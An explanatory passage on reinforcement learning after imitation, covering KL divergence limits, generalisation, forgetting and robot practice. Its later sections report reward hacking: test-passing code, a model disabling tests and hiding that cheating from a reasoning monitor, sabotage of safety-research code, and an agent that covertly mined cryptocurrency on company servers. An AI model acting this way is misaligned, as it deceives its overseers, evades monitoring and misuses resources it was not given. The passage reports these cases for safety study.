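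The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, which made mutual silence a quick and reliable source of reward. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came at the start, since silence is easy to predict once it has begun. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcripts to those of the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agents 89 per cent.

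A divergence of 10 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, but it is enough for a policy to always do something that the imitation does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, and they advise developers to track the total divergence rather than the average per token.

One proposed alternative is to measure divergence from the help-seeking imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour, so it very probably rules out anything the demonstrator would never do. When the alternative was proposed, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator for a large model, and people must also be available to answer its requests for help.

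### Does the second stage generalise better?

Chu and colleagues compared further SFT with RL from the same starting model, using equal amounts of computation. In their card game, the model has to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In their navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and is tested with relative ones such as "left". Two further tests change only what the model sees, with red suits instead of black in the card game and other cities instead of New York in the navigation task.

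| Change between training and test | Start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions, streets described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, streets shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

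RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. In the tests with new rules, though, SFT's harm is more striking than RL's benefit, which was only three or four percentage points in the card game. The RL agent could also revise its answer after a checking program responded. Under the new card rule, RL added 0.5 points with one check per problem and 6 points with ten, so its advantage may come partly from practice at correcting mistakes.

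Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, object that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations had no long written reasoning. They trained Qwen3-14B, with no prior fine-tuning, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions whose answers a program had checked. After one pass through the data, they got the usual result: the model was much better at mathematics but little better elsewhere, and it was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it also outperformed the original model on coding, science and following instructions.

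| Test | Original model | Checked mathematics solutions | Worked solutions to an arithmetic game | Lower-quality mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 95.1 | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 43.8 | 20.4 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 38.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 52.8 |

The third column is evidence against the idea that SFT only memorises, because an arithmetic game contains no science or programming. Ren and colleagues think the model learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking. Repeating examples also helped. With the number of training steps fixed, the model scored 59.9 per cent on the science test after eight passes through 2,500 examples, compared with 46.8 per cent after one pass through 20,000. Weaker models gained little from the same demonstrations and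 mostly learned to write at length.

These results are compatible with those of Chu and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Ren and colleagues tested whether good reasoning carries over to a new subject, whereas Chu and colleagues changed the rules of a task the model had already practised. A model can pass the first test and still fail the second. But a developer who stops SFT early, or uses poor demonstrations, may blame imitation for a problem that longer training or better demonstrations would fix. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and filters demonstrations to narrow the gap between SFT and RL in models that handle images.

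SFT on long reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, often after stating in their reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Safety declined much less when Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from the demonstrations.

Some recent comparisons still favour RL. In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to translate Swiss law, and RL gave better translations than SFT with all three. Their reward was the overlap between the model's translation and a reference translation, so both methods learned from the same labels. This reward suits translation because a translation can earn partial credit for wording that differs from the reference. The benefit of further training shrank as the models got larger.

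### Why RL forgets less

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, then tested the models on unrelated skills. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with RL had forgotten much less than those trained with SFT, even though the researchers used no KL penalty.

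What predicted forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured on the new task. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. In the language models it accounted for 71 per cent. (The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies the other way round from the penalty.)

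Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and makes the wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to find out which difference mattered.

| Method | Trains on the model's own answers | Pushes wrong answers down | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a standard RL method | Yes | Yes | Less |
| Copying only its own correct answers | Yes | No | Less |
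| SFT | No | No | More |
| SimPO, which contrasts right and wrong answers from elsewhere | No | Yes | More |

The improvement came from training on the model's own answers. The second method uses the reward only to choose which answers to keep, then trains the model on them with supervised learning. On-policy distillation also trains on the model's own answers, but it doesn't need a reward.

A variation on the warehouse example shows why it helps. Suppose the robot can clear the corridor from the left or the right with equal results, and currently clears it from the left with probability 0.27 and from the right with probability 0.03. If it copies only its own clearing runs, it ends up going left 90 per cent of the time, and its policy diverges from the starting policy by 1.2 nats. If it perfectly copies a demonstrator who always clears from the right, it earns the same reward but diverges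 by 3.5 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under some conditions on the policy, policy gradient training ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one.

In the digits experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels would move the model least, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. A designer can also add a KL penalty to SFT, as several of the methods that Xie and colleagues review do. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead give most weight to demonstrated tokens to which the model assigns neither very high nor very low probability. For the same gain on new skills, their method kept more of the old ones than ordinary SFT did.

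*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang et al., October 2026) examines how training on a teacher's correct answers can make a model worse. In its simplified setting, several tokens express the same answer, such as "4" and "four", and the teacher prefers one of them. SFT raises the preferred token's score above those of its equivalents. If the teacher's preference among wordings is stronger for one answer than for another, this can make the model choose the wrong answer on a task it had already learned. RL rewards every correct wording equally, so a model that begins with no preference never acquires one. This benefit comes from the reward itself, though the proof covers only a simple classifier under ideal training.

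Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured forgetting in 19 fine-tuned language models, most of them popular downloads. The models scored 33.2 points lower on average for general abilities than the models they came from. Those trained to estimate the nutrients in a meal would give a carbohydrate figure in response to "Hello, world!". Their remedy, which needs no training, is to have the original model read the fine-tuned model's answer and then write its own. On a mathematics competition this scored 53.8 per cent, against 56.0 for the fine-tuned models and 11.3 for the originals. It also restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions, but it requires running two models for each query.

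### A robot that practises

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, describe a robot system from the company Physical Intelligence that combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. Copying the attempts would not work, since, as Physical Intelligence explains, it would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes. The method, called Recap, first has to work out which actions helped:

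1. The robot's policy starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, followed by demonstrations of the task in hand.
2. The robot attempts the task. An expert watches some of the attempts and takes over to correct mistakes.
3. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1, and failing costs a large extra amount.
4. A second network learns to predict the return from each situation. In successful runs this amounts to the number of steps left.
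5. The designers use these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, and label the action "positive" or "negative". They always label human corrections "positive".
6. The policy trains by supervised learning on all the data, with the label as part of its input. In use, the robot receives the label "positive" and so produces the kind of action that went with it.

The last step turns reinforcement learning into a form of imitation. Suppose a warehouse robot delivers with probability 0.6, clears with probability 0.3 and crosses with probability 0.1, for an average return of 0.5. Delivering and clearing both have above-average returns, while crossing is below average. If the robot imitates only its above-average actions, it delivers two thirds of the time, clears one third of the time and never crosses. Its average return rises to 1.67. Delivering is now below average, so after a second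 round of attempts the robot always clears.

Amin and colleagues tested the system on folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the policy trained on the task's demonstrations alone. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections, raised successes per hour by 50 per cent. Each round of box assembly took 600 unaided and 360 supervised attempts. Box assembly got slower after the first round, then improved to twice its original rate.

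In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues think corrections are best for large mistakes, because even an expert who takes over can do little to improve a robot's speed or finer movements.

The robot still depended on people to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene. It also explored very little beyond the randomness already in its policy, which was reasonable because it had begun with good demonstrations. The worst outcome of most attempts was a badly folded shirt or spilt coffee, so the results provide little evidence about tasks in which a failed attempt could injure someone.

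Physical Intelligence announced a successor in April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model matches specialists fine-tuned for single tasks and can combine skills to do things absent from its training data. For example, it enabled a new robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot.

### The case for learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning can improve a policy in ways that no demonstrator could show it. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that if people judge an action before seeing what it does, the agent cannot discover strategies that those people underrate. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as a patient's heart rate or an exam result. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated some 100 million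 more by practising with a proof checker.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in 2026 that imitation also can't teach a machine how to keep learning. Somebody who spends a month working in a warehouse gets better at the job. A policy fitted to recordings of that month can reproduce what the person did at each stage, but that doesn't give it the learning process behind the improvement. If someone then moves the shelves, the policy may not adapt as the person would.

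Both arguments are strongest where outcomes are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm, as when a program writes proofs for a proof checker. They are weaker where outcomes are hard to check and failures are dangerous, as in a month of trial and error beside an open stairwell. Many of the things people care about are also hard to score.

### What the trials bring back

Developers have found their own models passing tests without doing the intended task. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that its newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the general problem. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model had found two ways to stop coding tests from running during its training, so that unfinished programs counted as correct. A second model caught most of this cheating by reading the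 first one's reasoning. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

Reward hacking can also lead to other misbehaviour. Later in 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of tests, although nobody had trained it to do that. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, but not the cheating.

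These models did their damage inside test environments, but an agent with access to live systems can do real harm while it is still being trained. *Let It Flow*, a report published by a group at Alibaba at the end of 2025, describes such a case with an agent called ROME. The company's firewall raised an alarm about traffic from the training servers. The team found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its task.

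### When to add the stage, and how far to go

RL after imitation is worth considering when the reward measures what the designer wants, failed attempts have minor or reversible consequences, and the imitated policy already succeeds occasionally. The last condition is easy to check, and it matters because GRPO scores each answer against others to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all the answers succeed or all fail. An and colleagues used groups of four. If the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, about three quarters of such groups contain both successes and failures. At 0.1 per cent, only one group in 250 does, and more demonstrations would be a better use of the money.

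If the policy does badly because its demonstrations are poor or SFT stopped too early, the designer should fix that before adding RL. Where labellers can judge each step reliably in advance but the final result is easy to fake, MONA is safer than ordinary RL.

How far to let the policy move from the imitation policy depends on which actions the imitation policy might already take. Making it always take an action that had probability $q$ moves it $-\ln q$ nats. The warehouse robot needs 1.2 nats to clear every time and 2.3 to cross the stairwell every time, so a limit of 1.5 lets it always clear but not always cross. If the reward were wrong, the robot could still cross on some runs, so the penalty is no substitute for blocking dangerous actions. A cautious designer starts with a small total limit, raises it in stages, and returns to the last good version if results on an independent check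 get worse.

During training, the designer should watch:

- **The reward alongside a measure that training doesn't use.** The two can move apart, as they did for the shopping chatbots.
- **The total divergence over a whole task.** A sudden jump followed by very little change is what the silent teacher produced.
- **Old skills and refusals of harmful requests.** Both can decline while the new task goes well.
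- **A sample of complete runs, including the agent's reasoning.** The designer should keep this reasoning out of the reward, or the agent may learn to hide what it is doing.
- **Network connections, files and computing use.** Alibaba's first warning came from its firewall, and an agent in training should have no route to live systems in the first place.
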